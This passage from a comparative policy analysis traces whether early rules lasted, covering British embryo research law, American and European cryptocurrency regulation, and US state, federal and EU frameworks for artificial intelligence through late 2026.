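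But a light burden can't explain why Parliament kept allowing embryo research at all. Opponents cared a great deal and repeatedly forced votes on it. Any government with a Commons majority could have banned the research, but it has stayed legal through three changes of governing party.

The parties' neutrality seems to be the most important reason the limit lasted in Britain. The American board of 1979 had also consulted widely and reached the same limit, so early deliberation was evidently not enough. In the United States the parties took opposite sides on abortion, and embryo research became part of that conflict. British parties had left abortion to individual conscience since the 1960s. The debate of the 1980s therefore did not create this custom, but the free votes of 1990 extended it to embryos. A comparison of two countries that differ in many other ways can't prove that neutrality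 was the main reason.

The long argument probably affected which rule Britain adopted more than how long the rule lasted. If Parliament had settled the question in February 1985, it might well have banned the research. The delay gave patients and scientists five years to organize, and hundreds of MPs turned out for a vote that most had skipped the first time. Germany passed a strict embryo protection law in 1990, and its ban has lasted too, so a British ban might have been just as durable.

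The British framework counts as *kept and added to*. Most of the additions gave scientists and doctors new permissions, but each came with licensing, and the research limit has not changed. Extending the limit to 30 days would not change that classification, because scientists would still need a license and the law would still set a fixed limit.

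## Cryptocurrency: guidance, enforcement and new statutes

When Bitcoin appeared in 2009, no American statute mentioned cryptocurrency, so regulators applied laws that Congress had passed between 1933 and 1970. The White House had similarly relied on existing laws for engineered crops in 1986, but it also settled which agency would handle which product. That question is still open for cryptocurrency.

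A *token* is an entry in a *blockchain*, a shared record kept by many computers so that no single bank or company has to run it. The holder can transfer the token, usually for money. Which regulator is in charge depends on what the token resembles. If it works as money, the companies that move it must follow the Treasury's rules against money laundering. If it is a commodity, like wheat or gold, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can punish fraud in its sale but has little power to supervise the markets where people buy it outright. If it is a security, like a share of stock, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can make the seller register and publish detailed accounts, and any exchange that lists it must register too. Companies find the securities rules by far the most expensive, so most disputes have been about whether tokens are securities.

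### Orange groves and the DAO

The Securities Act of 1933 covers stocks, bonds and "investment contracts", a term it doesn't define. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946 in a case about a Florida citrus grove. The W. J. Howey Company sold narrow strips of the grove, mostly to people who lived far away and knew nothing about farming. It also offered them a contract under which it would tend the trees, sell the fruit and send them the profits. Although the buyers received deeds to the land, the court decided that they had made an investment in Howey's business.

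The resulting *Howey test* is met when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The original wording, which Reed Smith's *SEC exercises jurisdiction over initial coin offerings* (2017) repeats, required the profits to come "solely" from others' efforts, but later courts relaxed this.

The SEC first applied the test to a token in 2017. The year before, people connected with a German company called Slock.it had created The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Buyers paid for its tokens in ether, Ethereum's own currency, worth about $150 million in all. A hacker took roughly a third of it before the fund had financed anything. The SEC went through the test as follows:

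- *Money.* Buyers paid in ether rather than dollars, but an investment "need not take the form of cash", as JD Supra's *Funds Talk* (2017) quotes the SEC.
- *A common enterprise.* The ether went into one pool, so the buyers would gain or lose together.
- *Expected profits.* The fund would pay for projects and share the earnings with token holders.
- *The efforts of others.* Holders could vote on projects, but only on those that "curators" chosen by Slock.it had approved. Thousands of anonymous strangers could hardly manage a fund by themselves.

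Bitcoin fails the last part, because nobody sold it to finance a business and its buyers don't depend on a particular manager. Most tokens are somewhere between Bitcoin and The DAO. A company sells them to pay for building a network, and then, if the plan works, the network runs without much help from the company.

### Four early rules

The first important American rule dealt with money laundering. In March 2013 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN (2013), explained how its existing regulations applied to virtual currency. Someone who buys bitcoin to pay for goods is a "user" and has no special duties. A business that exchanges virtual currency, or issues and redeems it, is a money transmitter and must register with the Treasury, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Virtual currency fit easily into the existing rules because they already covered "other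 value that substitutes for currency". FinCEN wrote the guidance after receiving questions from financial institutions, law enforcement and regulators, and few other people noticed it.

The guidance was wrong, or at least too broad, on one point. It treated anyone who created new bitcoins and sold them for dollars as a money transmitter, which would have covered hobbyists using a computer at home. FinCEN corrected this in a ruling ten months later.

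New York went further in June 2015, when its financial regulator, then under Benjamin Lawsky, began requiring a special license, known as the BitLicense, for companies that store or exchange virtual currency for New Yorkers. A licensee must hold enough capital, protect its systems against hackers and get approval before introducing a materially new product. The first draft of the rule drew more than 3,000 comments, many from angry bitcoin enthusiasts. Several companies, including the exchange Kraken, left the state.

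Next, in July 2017, the SEC published a report on The DAO. The agency didn't punish anyone but warned the market that securities law could apply to tokens "regardless of the terminology or technology used", as the SEC (2017) put it in the announcement.

In June 2018 William Hinman, who ran the SEC division that reviews companies' disclosures, said in a speech that current sales of ether were not sales of securities. He reasoned that a token might start as a security and stop being one once its network became decentralized enough that buyers no longer relied on its founders. The speech moved the price of ether at once, but Hinman was giving his own view, not the commission's. Internal emails made public in 2023 showed that colleagues had warned him his reasoning would cause confusion.

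Specialists wrote all four. Only the BitLicense was a new binding regulation, although FinCEN's guidance had nearly the same effect because it interpreted existing binding regulations. The DAO report was an agency's reading of a statute and a Supreme Court case. The speech had no legal force, yet for several years it was the best available evidence of the legal status of the second-largest cryptocurrency.

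### The boom, the crash and the election

In November 2021 the price of a bitcoin reached about $69,000, and all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion. That year the Pew Research Center found that 16% of Americans had invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency. Exchanges bought so many advertisements for the February 2022 Super Bowl that people called it the Crypto Bowl.

One of those advertisers was FTX, a large exchange based in the Bahamas. It went bankrupt in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing. By then the whole market had lost more than two-thirds of its peak value. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to Democrats in that year's elections and had lobbied for a bill to put the CFTC in charge of much of the market. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

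New York's license looked better after the crash, since FTX had never obtained one and its American branch did not serve New Yorkers. But in the same month, customers of Gemini, which New York did supervise, lost access to about $900 million in a lending program, though they eventually got it back.

The SEC became much tougher under Gary Gensler, who took over as chairman in 2021 and thought that most tokens were securities and that the law was already clear. The agency brought more than 100 cryptocurrency cases during his tenure, and in June 2023 it sued the two best-known exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, for operating without registration. The SEC had already sued Ripple, the company behind the token XRP, in December 2020, under a chairman whom Donald Trump had appointed, so the policy was not entirely a Democratic one.

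The industry called this "regulation by enforcement", because companies learned what the rules were when the SEC sued them. Coinbase had formally asked for written rules in 2022. The SEC refused, and a federal appeals court later found its reasons inadequate. The complaint had some merit, since even judges disagreed about how the law applied. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Ripple's sales to institutions were securities offerings but its sales through exchanges were not, and another judge there rejected this distinction within weeks. Gensler's defenders could answer that Congress had deliberately defined securities broadly, so that promoters couldn't avoid the law by renaming what they sold. They could also point out that companies asking for clear rules often want rules they would be able to meet.

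Public interest faded after the crash. According to the Federal Reserve, the share of adults who had held or used cryptocurrency in the previous year fell from 12% in 2021 to 7% in 2023, or about 18 million people. The industry preferred a figure of 52 million owners, from a survey commissioned by Coinbase, and told politicians that these owners were a voting bloc.

The industry also spent heavily on the 2024 elections. A political committee called Fairshake and its two affiliates raised over $200 million, mostly from Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and spent more than $130 million. About $40 million of this went to defeating Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and another $10 million went to opposing Katie Porter in California's Democratic primary for the Senate. Both candidates lost. The advertisements rarely mentioned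 cryptocurrency and instead attacked or praised candidates on subjects that voters cared about more. AI companies have since copied this method.

Trump said in 2021 that bitcoin seemed like a scam. In July 2024 he told a bitcoin conference in Nashville that he would make America the "crypto capital of the planet" and fire Gensler on his first day.

### The reversal

Gensler resigned on the day Trump took office in January 2025. Three days later the SEC withdrew Staff Accounting Bulletin 121. The March 2022 bulletin told companies that held cryptocurrency for customers to record it as a liability on their own balance sheets, with a matching asset. Banks don't do this with the stocks they hold for customers, and under bank capital rules the requirement made holding cryptocurrency too expensive for most of them. The SEC's accountants had reason to worry, since customers of a bankrupt custodian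 may have to wait for repayment alongside its other creditors.

Congress had already tried to cancel the bulletin in May 2024 under the Congressional Review Act. The resolution passed the House by 228 to 182 and the Senate by 60 to 38, with support from a fair number of Democrats, but Joe Biden vetoed it. Although the bulletin was only staff guidance, majorities in both chambers could not remove it while the president supported it. The SEC's new leadership later removed it within three days of taking over.

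The lawsuits ended nearly as fast. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase in February 2025, Kraken in March and Binance in May. It dismissed the Coinbase case "with prejudice", which means that a later commission can't bring the same claims again, though it could sue Coinbase over what it does in future.

Congress then passed its first major statute on the subject, the GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025. It regulates *stablecoins*, tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, normally one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar safe assets for every dollar of tokens, and must publish its holdings monthly. It may not pay interest to holders, a restriction banks wanted because they feared losing deposits. Stablecoins from approved issuers are neither securities nor commodities. The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30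 and the House 308 to 122. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

A second bill, the CLARITY Act, would settle who regulates all the other tokens. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 to 134. The Senate's version would divide the work between the SEC and the CFTC and give the larger part to the CFTC, a much smaller agency (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). Critics suspect this is why the industry likes the bill. Companies deny this and say they mainly want rules that don't change with each president.

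On September 15, 2026, the bill failed in the Senate 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed. Four Republicans joined the Democrats in voting no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The vote was only on whether to take up the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026), so the Senate has never voted on the bill itself. One obstacle was the money that officials, including Trump, were making from cryptocurrency. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, had supported the bill in committee but wanted stronger rules against this self-dealing before he would vote for it on the floor, according to Roll Call's *Crypto bill in limbo as stakeholders ramp up recess efforts* (2026). Democrats also feared that companies could avoid securities law by selling stock-like interests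 as tokens. Cynthia Lummis, the Wyoming Republican who has led the effort, says the bill already covers anything equivalent to a security.

As of early December 2026, the CLARITY Act is not law, and there is no sign of a second vote. Unless it passes first, it will lapse on January 3, when the current Congress ends. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thinks a Democratic rewrite next year is more likely than passage by the current Congress.

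Meanwhile the SEC has done much of what the bill would do. In March 2026 it issued an interpretation that sorts crypto assets into five classes, of which only "digital securities" are securities in themselves. It names sixteen tokens as digital commodities, including ether and XRP, according to Cahill's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* notes that these classifications directly contradict some of the agency's earlier lawsuits. Even a commodity can come with an investment contract if its seller promises to build something that will make it valuable, but the contract can end once the seller has kept the promise or plainly abandoned it. The idea that a token can stop being subject to securities law recalls Hinman's speech, though the interpretation depends more on the seller's promises than on decentralization.

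The SEC could act quickly because an interpretation needs no public comment period, as Regulatory & Compliance's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* (2026) explains, but a future commission can drop it just as quickly. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) says the interpretation doesn't necessarily bind courts and leaves open how state securities laws apply. The interpretation itself, SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), acknowledges that *Howey* is still binding. Courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so an investor who lost money on one of the sixteen tokens could ask a judge to ignore the list.

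The SEC has therefore begun to write firmer rules, which a later commission would find harder to undo. In August 2026 it proposed letting companies sell tokens without full registration, up to $5 million over four years for a new project or $75 million a year for a larger one (WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026)). The proposal would also pre-empt state registration requirements (Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026)), and there is no sign that the SEC has made it final. Two days after the Senate vote, the agency let certain crypto projects support trading in tokenized stocks for five years without registering as exchanges or dealers (Law360's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption For Tokenized Stock Trading*). Its chairman, Paul Atkins, now wants formal rules for tokenized securities too (CoinLab's *SEC's Atkins signals formal rules for tokenized securities*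 (2026)).

### One regulation for Europe

The European Union wrote a single law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). The Commission proposed it in September 2020, partly because Facebook's plan for its own currency had alarmed finance ministers the year before. The Parliament approved it by 517 votes to 38 in April 2023, five months after FTX collapsed. The rules for stablecoins applied from June 2024 and the rest from December.

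Under MiCA, most companies that offer a token to the public must publish a document describing it and its risks, and are liable if the document misleads people. Stablecoin issuers need authorization and reserves. An exchange needs a license from one member state and can then serve customers in all of them. Tether, the issuer of the world's largest stablecoin, did not seek authorization, so the big exchanges had stopped offering its token to European customers by early 2025.

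European regulators still have to decide which tokens are securities, because MiCA excludes tokens that count as financial instruments. Those fall under older securities laws, and member states have defined them somewhat differently. But MiCA still sets duties and assigns a regulator for tokens that aren't securities, so the classification matters much less than in the United States. The main complaint about MiCA is that companies can seek a license in the most lenient member state. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision to the European Securities and Markets Authority.

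MiCA is an awkward test of whether early rules last, because officials drafted it before the boom and legislators adopted it after the crash, and public attention has not yet risen again since. Like any EU regulation, it is also hard to repeal.

### The public or the industry?

Ordinary voters did not demand the American reversal. In a 2024 Pew survey, 63% of adults had little or no confidence that the current ways to invest in, trade or use cryptocurrency were reliable and safe. Cryptocurrency was never close to the top of voters' concerns, and the industry's advertisements avoided the subject. Regulators became stricter just after FTX failed, when the public was paying the most attention.

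This fits Culpepper's claim about business power quite well. The industry lost influence when its failures were front-page news and regained it when most people had stopped following the issue. It is also a case of policy feedback working against a rule. Gensler's lawsuits threatened the survival of a few rich companies, which gave them a strong reason to spend heavily, while the investors he meant to protect had no organization of their own. Jordan and Moore suspected that regulation creates opponents like these.

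The industry's money probably explains less than the industry and its critics think. Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown, who lost by under four, might well have lost anyway. Legislators may still have concluded that opposing the industry was dangerous, since 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act. But no Democrat voted to take up the CLARITY Act in September 2026, although Fairshake's network had spent about $10 million each to help elect Gallego and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. By then cryptocurrency was tied to the president's own income, which Democratic voters did care about.

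The rules' legal form mattered at least as much. The SEC had set out its position in a report, a staff bulletin and lawsuits, all of which new leadership could abandon without Congress's approval. If a statute had classified most tokens as securities, the industry would have needed 60 Senate votes to change it, more than it could get in September.

### Which rules lasted

The anti-money-laundering duties held up best. The 2013 guidance was still in place in June 2026, with a 2019 supplement, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026). Congress put the guidance's central idea into statute in January 2021 by amending the Bank Secrecy Act to cover "value that substitutes for currency". The amendment was part of the defense bill that Trump had vetoed over Section 230. The GENIUS Act extended the same duties to stablecoin issuers.

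Penalties under these rules have been severe. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The exchange OKX pleaded guilty in February 2025, a month into Trump's second term, and paid more than $500 million. Enforcement has since softened. Trump pardoned Binance's founder in October 2025, and the Justice Department has said it will bring fewer such cases. But few have disputed the duties themselves. Police and prosecutors want the records, banks won't deal with an exchange that doesn't keep them, and neither Republicans nor Democrats want to defend money launderers. Large exchanges have also accepted the cost, which is far lower than that of registering as a securities exchange.

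FinCEN's framework is *kept and added to*. Some drift is likely, because the guidance assumes that a business stands between buyer and seller, but people can now trade through software that no company operates. New York's license is also *kept and added to*, since the state has added requirements on stablecoin reserves and on which tokens a company may list. Most large exchanges eventually applied for the license. MiCA is *kept*, but only provisionally, because it has been in full effect for less than two years.

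The SEC's treatment of tokens as securities is harder to classify. *Reversed back and forth* is the best label, because the agency's interpretation changes with the presidency. It could also be called conversion and labelled "narrowed in practice", since the agency has given a narrower meaning to the 1933 statute and the *Howey* test, neither of which has changed. Ether is the clearest example of the reversals. An SEC official said in 2018 that it was not a security, the agency opened an investigation in 2023 into whether it was, and the commission declared it a commodity in 2026. If the next president appoints a chair with views like Gensler's, the March 2026 interpretation could be gone within weeks, unless Congress or a finished SEC rule has replaced it by then.

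## Artificial intelligence: the first American and European frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The first general rules for AI are only a few years old, and governments have already changed most of them. President Joe Biden issued the first broad American framework in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it fifteen months later. Colorado passed the first broad state law in 2024 and rewrote it before it took effect. The European Union also adopted its AI Act in 2024, then postponed the largest part of it. Few voters followed these changes, so they are better evidence of how companies and parties influence rules than of what happens to rules when the public is paying attention.

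### How much voters cared in 2026

Very few Americans based their votes on AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. In an open-ended New York Times/Siena poll that October, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue for their vote, while 22% named the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 3% considered AI the country's most important problem. On election day, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). After the election, AI ranked last on the Republican polling firm Cygnal's list of what drove people's votes, at 1%.

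Even these small numbers are new. AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and above crime and gun policy in a second New York Times poll of battleground states.

Voters cared much more about data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need. Towns and counties held 41 ballot contests on them that November, and opponents of development won 40 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Exit polls found big majorities against building one nearby (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*). But people can object to a data center because of their electricity bills or their water without having any opinion on how a company should test an AI model. So although the ballot results are good evidence that voters will act against the industry on local, concrete questions, they do little to show that voters support any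 particular AI law.

Candidates evidently thought the subject would help them. In *The AI Election* (2026), the campaign group Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, costing about $60 million. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group wants politicians to run on this issue, and it included advertisements about tax breaks and billionaire donors, so its count exaggerates how much the campaigns discussed AI itself. Still, generous counting alone can't explain such a large increase. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics on which Democrats spent advertising money, according to Hashim and colleagues.

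*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two rival networks of super PACs with donors from the AI industry put $50.7 million into the primaries. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. Investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, financed one network, Leading the Future. The other, Public First, supports tighter rules, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two networks spent $21.3 million of the total for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) notes that their advertisements largely avoided AI. The cryptocurrency industry's advertisements in 2024 had likewise largely avoided cryptocurrency.

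By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge says this was because they had realized how unpopular AI was. That is plausible, although a group that wants allies in the next Congress also has good reasons to back candidates who are sure to win. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, and so did the industry's biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina. But Democrats won nearly everywhere that night, so these losses don't show that AI money hurt anyone.

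Voters have not yet divided by party on AI policy. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The local votes on data centers also differed little between Democratic and Republican areas. Poll respondents disagreed sharply about Trump's handling of AI, which 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of, but people tend to answer such questions according to what they think of the president. AI is politicized, because candidates and donors now fight over it openly, but it has only begun to be salient, and most of the polarization is among politicians.

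### How state AI bills became partisan

Some state legislators had divided over AI well before most voters thought about it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied this early period, from 2019 to 2022, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI at once than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed over methods, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Democrats were also almost three times as likely to think that the risks of police using AI outweighed the benefits.

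The researchers also traced four laws through committee hearings and votes. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias, but some Republicans denied that racial bias was a concern. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept one that opened the software's documents to public inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. Its strongest backer was a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail.

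In Illinois, by contrast, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A 2021 amendment required some employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no penalties.

Colorado's two laws show that party conflict did not grow steadily. In 2021, civil rights and consumer groups faced ten insurance associations over a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, which passed on a party-line vote. A year later, more Republicans supported a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, even though it was stricter. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

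Jacobson and colleagues use these cases to identify four things that can split the parties, all partly within sponsors' control: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who testifies, and which existing political fight the bill becomes part of. They call the last choice "subsystem shopping". Sponsors of a bill on police software, for example, can present it as a question of government technology to avoid the old argument about crime. The researchers also warn that early agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", since a Republican may accept a notice requirement expecting no further rules, while a Democrat sees it as a first step.

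A survey with a response rate of about 2% is weak evidence, and four enacted laws can't show how many other bills died because of party conflict. But later events have supported the argument about discrimination. When Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, he singled out one, a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming in the order that it might force AI models to give false answers.

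### Biden's order and what outlived it

White House staff wrote Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 in a few months, building on promises that leading AI companies had made to them that summer. Congress had no part in it. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, but one required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Probably no model had used that much computing power at the time. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense.

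Republicans objected to this use of emergency powers and to the order's passages on discrimination, and they promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The change of party adequately explains the revocation. Some technology investors had campaigned against the order, but there is no sign that many voters had an opinion about it.

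The reporting duty ended with the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the duty permanent, but never finished the regulation. Other parts survived. In June 2025 the new administration renamed the department's AI Safety Institute, created to test advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center kept testing models, including Chinese ones. Federal agencies also kept the chief AI officers Biden had told them to appoint, and Trump's budget office still required agencies to check uses of AI that could seriously affect people. The new administration had to decide about each part separately, and it found some useful.

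In early June 2026 Trump returned to the problem that Biden's reporting duty had addressed, signing an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order called for government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

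A company that has seen this happen to a competitor will probably not treat the reviews as optional. Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, so using them to stop a release at home is conversion, and a bolder case of it than Biden's use of the Defense Production Act. The rules were also much less public. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework worked.

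Biden's framework is best labelled *replaced*. Trump revoked the original order, issued a new one covering the same models, and kept part of the old system under another name. The next president could easily revoke Trump's order too, in which case *reversed back and forth* would be the better label. Trump's administration came to office promising fewer rules, so security concerns seem to be why it restored federal review.

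### California, New York and Colorado

California first tried a stricter approach. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The legislature passed the bill that August. Google, Meta, OpenAI and many investors opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them.

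Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along similar lines, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, describe how they tested each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn about such risks. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, but it cannot approve or block a model.

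SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026 and counts as *kept*, though it has been in force for less than a year. It requires little that the leading companies had not already promised to do, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Such a light rule attracts little determined opposition, which helps it last but may also mean that it changes little. The companies had the most influence earlier, when they helped defeat SB 1047.

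New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path in less time. In June 2025, the legislature passed a bill by Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes that would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, with much smaller fines than they had voted for. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is too early to give it a label. Industry pressure shaped the act before it became law, and the industry's $21.3 million fight over Bores then brought it far more attention than the bill had drawn in Albany.

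Colorado's 2024 law dealt with a different danger, discrimination by AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Companies would have had to assess the effects of their systems and tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law in May 2024 but wrote that he had reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

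Businesses, including many that only used AI, complained about the cost for the next two years. In August 2025 legislators couldn't agree on a revision, so they postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on January 1, 2027. The new version drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the required assessments, and mainly gives people notice, an explanation and a chance to have a person review the decision.

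The 2024 law therefore counts as *replaced*, and it never took effect. Industry and a hostile federal government caused this, while Democrats controlled the state throughout. The late start made the law easy to undo because companies could foresee its costs, but no Coloradan had yet benefited from it by, for example, challenging a rejected loan application.

Other states have kept legislating. By June 2026 Illinois also had a frontier safety law. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked him to veto it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most are narrower than California's or Colorado's laws.

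### Pre-emption in Congress

Congress could end many of these state laws at once. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the ban.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Republican governors, state attorneys general from both parties and online child-safety groups had objected to it. The ban would have blocked state laws without replacing them, because Congress had no federal AI standard ready. This was a kind of public pressure, but it came from officials and organized groups who could point to specific laws they wanted to keep. Few ordinary voters had heard of the ban. The margin also overstates the opposition, since senators who had favored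 the ban joined the majority once it was clearly going to lose.

Trump next tried to act without Congress. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so in his order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband fund that the administration was using against California's net neutrality law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

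Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then drafted a bill that offered federal safety requirements in exchange for pre-emption. They published the 269-page draft on June 4, according to Roll Call. It would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Much of this closely resembles California's SB 53, so the state law had influenced federal policy even if Congress was about to displace it.

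The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, though not their use. Trahan's office acknowledged in a document that the bill would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The document said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The bill did not distinguish federalizing these laws from pre-empting them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Public First and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake". His group had already started advertising against it in Massachusetts.

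The ban's sunset clause was a sensible concession, because a rule on model development could look out of date within three years. But the states would still have been unable to respond during those years, and opponents doubted that Congress would let the ban lapse on time.

The formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on July 23. It covered only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations and barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19, sixteen days after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stronger state laws would survive. By November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

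Trahan had faced criticism of pre-emption for months, and the elections then gave her party a House majority that could pass a bill without Republican votes. The two causes are hard to separate, but the change of party control probably mattered more, since the advertisements in June had not stopped her from introducing a ceiling in July. Mass opinion influenced the outcome only indirectly, because voters chose the new majority mainly for other reasons.

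CCIA argues that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's assumptions. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow fifty sets of rules. But a federal floor doesn't solve that problem, because states could still set stricter rules, so companies have much less reason to support the revised bill.

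As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI statute, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger bill, with mandatory testing and narrower pre-emption, in the first few months of 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but that differences between states will remain. Hashim's timing seems too optimistic, because Democrats would still need Trump's signature and some Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. The Kids Online Safety Act has been stalled for years despite far broader support.

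### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after an expert group and a public consultation that few voters noticed. The act would regulate AI according to its use, banning a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. For high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, it would impose detailed duties, including risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbots would have to identify themselves, and most other software would face no new rules.

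General-purpose models did not fit easily into this design, because the same model can write a poem for one customer and sort job applications for another. National governments had begun to discuss such systems before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but had mostly postponed the details. In June 2023, the European Parliament added specific duties for developers of the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, had lobbied hard against binding rules.

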